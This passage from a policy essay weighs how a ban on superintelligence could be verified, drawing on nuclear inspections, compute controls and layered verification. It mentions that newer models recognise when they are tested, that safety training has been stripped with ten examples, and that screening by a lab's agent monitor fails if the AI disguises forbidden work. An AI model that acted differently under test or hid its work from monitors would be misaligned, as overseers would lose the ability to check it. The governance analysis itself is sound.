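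A company that declares a conditional aim resembles a hedging state, because it can build every part of the capability while truthfully saying that it has not decided to take the last step. But a hedging state usually hides its wish for a bomb, while the companies announce that they want superintelligence and leave open whether they will build it. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as saying that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A company could hold that view and still want superintelligence later, or support the one-sentence call for a ban, which would lift the prohibition once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

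At present, an AI company also risks little by declaring that it is pursuing superintelligence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts the stigma attached to nuclear weapons with the prestige attached to advanced AI. A company may claim to be close to superintelligence to impress investors and recruits, even if its engineers work on customer service software. Once a ban came into force, the same company would have every reason to renounce the aim, sincerely or not. Inspectors couldn't assume that the old statement still held or that the new one was true.

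Inspectors could ask a company that had given up trying to build superintelligence to open its records, as South Africa did after giving up its nuclear weapons, and to show what had happened to the research team, its computers and its unfinished models. Scher expects that current leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic would remain lawful businesses under a ban, serving existing models, so they would have ordinary accounts where inspectors could trace the change.

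Published material is less informative when the company chooses what to publish. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its staff's use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The researchers whom Israel briefed on the Iranian archive had a similar problem, since they saw only what officials had selected.

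Anthropic has since said that it will place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees. If this works as described, they would have much more access than the Agency ever had in Iran. But they would be there at the company's invitation, which it could withdraw.

### Where the comparison breaks down

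*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. It also summarises critics' objections to the comparison, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, is developed by private companies and changes quickly.

#### Nothing to weigh

The Agency can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and estimate how many weapons it could make. No one can measure the capabilities of an AI system in a similar way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that, unless this problem is solved, an "IAEA for AI" would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation", meaning that it would have inspectors and a board but no reliable way of assessing what AI systems can do.

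Testing the models is the obvious substitute. If all research had stopped, an unexplained jump in what a company's models could do would suggest cheating. Scher includes such tests among his methods but regards them only as a reason to investigate further, partly because newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Even a perfect measurement might measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that this limit makes the world safer.

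*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example of what physical inspection can do. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart by their warheads. There is no comparable test for distinguishing outwardly similar AI models before one of them does harm. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

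#### No template of an innocent laboratory

The Carnegie framework compares a suspect nuclear programme with a template of a genuine civil one. A similar template for AI would be hard to draw up if *The Tragedy of Productivity* is right that civilian and military AI are identical technologies used in different settings, with no equivalent of the enrichment level to tell them apart.

This objection is strong against a ban on military AI but weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which has to separate AI by how capable it is rather than by whether its use is military or civilian. A template could then describe a company that runs existing models for customers, uses most of its chips for that, and limits its research to particular applications. The law would create much of this template, as safety conventions created part of the nuclear one. At present the leading companies look nothing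 like it, so an inspector who applied it now would find the whole industry guilty.

#### Unsought capabilities, private firms and speed

A company might produce superintelligence by accident, so evidence that nobody there is seeking it is less reassuring than evidence that nobody in a nuclear program is seeking a bomb.

Private ownership makes some kinds of investigation easier. A state can refuse inspectors and bear the consequences, whereas a court can order a search of a company and send its managers to prison. Employees can also leave and talk. Ghaffary mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A scientist on a secret weapons programme could hardly do that. But domestic courts are no help if the government shares the company's interests or wants its technology for itself. An international inspector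 would then have to deal with a state, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that any such agency would face the IAEA's limits, because it would operate only with its members' consent.

Speed may be the most serious difference. The Agency's inquiry into Iran began in 2002, and in 2026 the Board was still arguing about events from 2003. *From Disclosure* counts this as a general weakness of the nuclear system, which can tolerate ambiguity for decades. In AI, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months. A list of suspicious equipment and methods, like the Agency's Physical Model, would need constant revision, and the technology in a dispute might be obsolete before the dispute was settled, even if that took only two years.

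### Computing power as the scarce input

Hatz answers the critics by arguing that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely alike. It offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. On this view, learning that a nuclear method would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but it does not help an inspector, who needs a method that works.

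Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers a more practical defence. He argues that computing power is the proper counterpart of uranium, because the most advanced training runs need so many chips that inspectors can detect and count them. The supply of chips is also more concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield thought in 2024 that by 2030 the largest run could need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, which would be very hard to hide.

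He also says his argument would be much weaker if more computing stopped producing better AI, if training became much more efficient, or if developers could spread a run over many small sites. Some of this is already happening. Gomes notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under severe American export restrictions, released a model in January 2025 that it claimed rivalled the leading systems at a fraction of the cost. Anyone could download it, and people can adapt such models on ordinary hardware. Researchers have removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples for less than $0.20. Gomes expects that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will push users to places where nobody can monitor them.

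A bomb contains its uranium, so if inspectors account for all of a country's enriched uranium, the country has none left for a hidden bomb. Chips are more like centrifuges, which make the dangerous product but are not part of it. After training, the model is a file that somebody can copy to another building in minutes or hours, so inspectors could count every chip correctly without knowing how many copies of the model exist.

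Controlling computing power is therefore a good way to stop new large training runs, but a poor way to control models that already exist. Computing power is also concentrated geographically, which makes it easier to control. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it.

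Chemical weapons may be a better comparison in some respects, because many industries use the chemicals involved and inspectors cannot rely on tracking one rare material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how the treaty against chemical weapons sorts substances into schedules by risk. The treaty also allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no member has ever used that right, which suggests that a strong inspection power may be of little use if governments are unwilling to accuse each other.

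### Layers of verification

Since every method has gaps, most proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
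| Features in the chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total use, and trusted computers re-run samples | Somebody has to build the trusted computers |
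| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal a violation | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other governments cannot easily check it |

The layers are valuable because they are largely independent, so a shared weakness could make them much less effective. Suppose each layer would miss a given violation 30% of the time. Six independent layers would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. If there were a 10% chance that whatever defeats one layer defeats them all, a violation would escape about 3% of the time, about 40 times as often. A hidden data centre could be such a weakness, because chips, taps and sensors are no use at a site nobody knows about. The staff of a secret state project might also all be under the same guard.

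The layers also cover only large-scale activity, because Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Scher, who deals with research on any scale, lists 28 methods and concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. He thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence would probably be the best ways to find them. He cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

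Most of these methods would show only what somebody did, not what they wanted. Interviews could show what somebody wanted, and so could the sting operations on Scher's list, in which an undercover agent offers a researcher a place in an illegal project or asks a chip owner to rent chips to such a project. Somebody who accepts has shown that they are willing to break the rules, but not necessarily that they are interested in superintelligence, since they might be doing it for the money.

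If AI systems come to do most AI research, a secret project will need few or no people who could report it. Scher expects that it would then need only computing power. He adds that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and that an AI can produce a far more complete record of its work than a human researcher does.

Anthropic already keeps such records for its own purposes. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it made that month. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human. Scher proposes similar automatic screening for forbidden research, with a human reviewing the results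 only when necessary. Such screening would work at a declared laboratory that kept the monitor running, as long as neither the AI nor its users disguised the work. It would not help at a site inspectors had not found.

Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or spying on people, and Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so governments could begin sooner if they were willing to give inspectors enough access. But most of the methods they examined would still need years of development, and Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on AI research.
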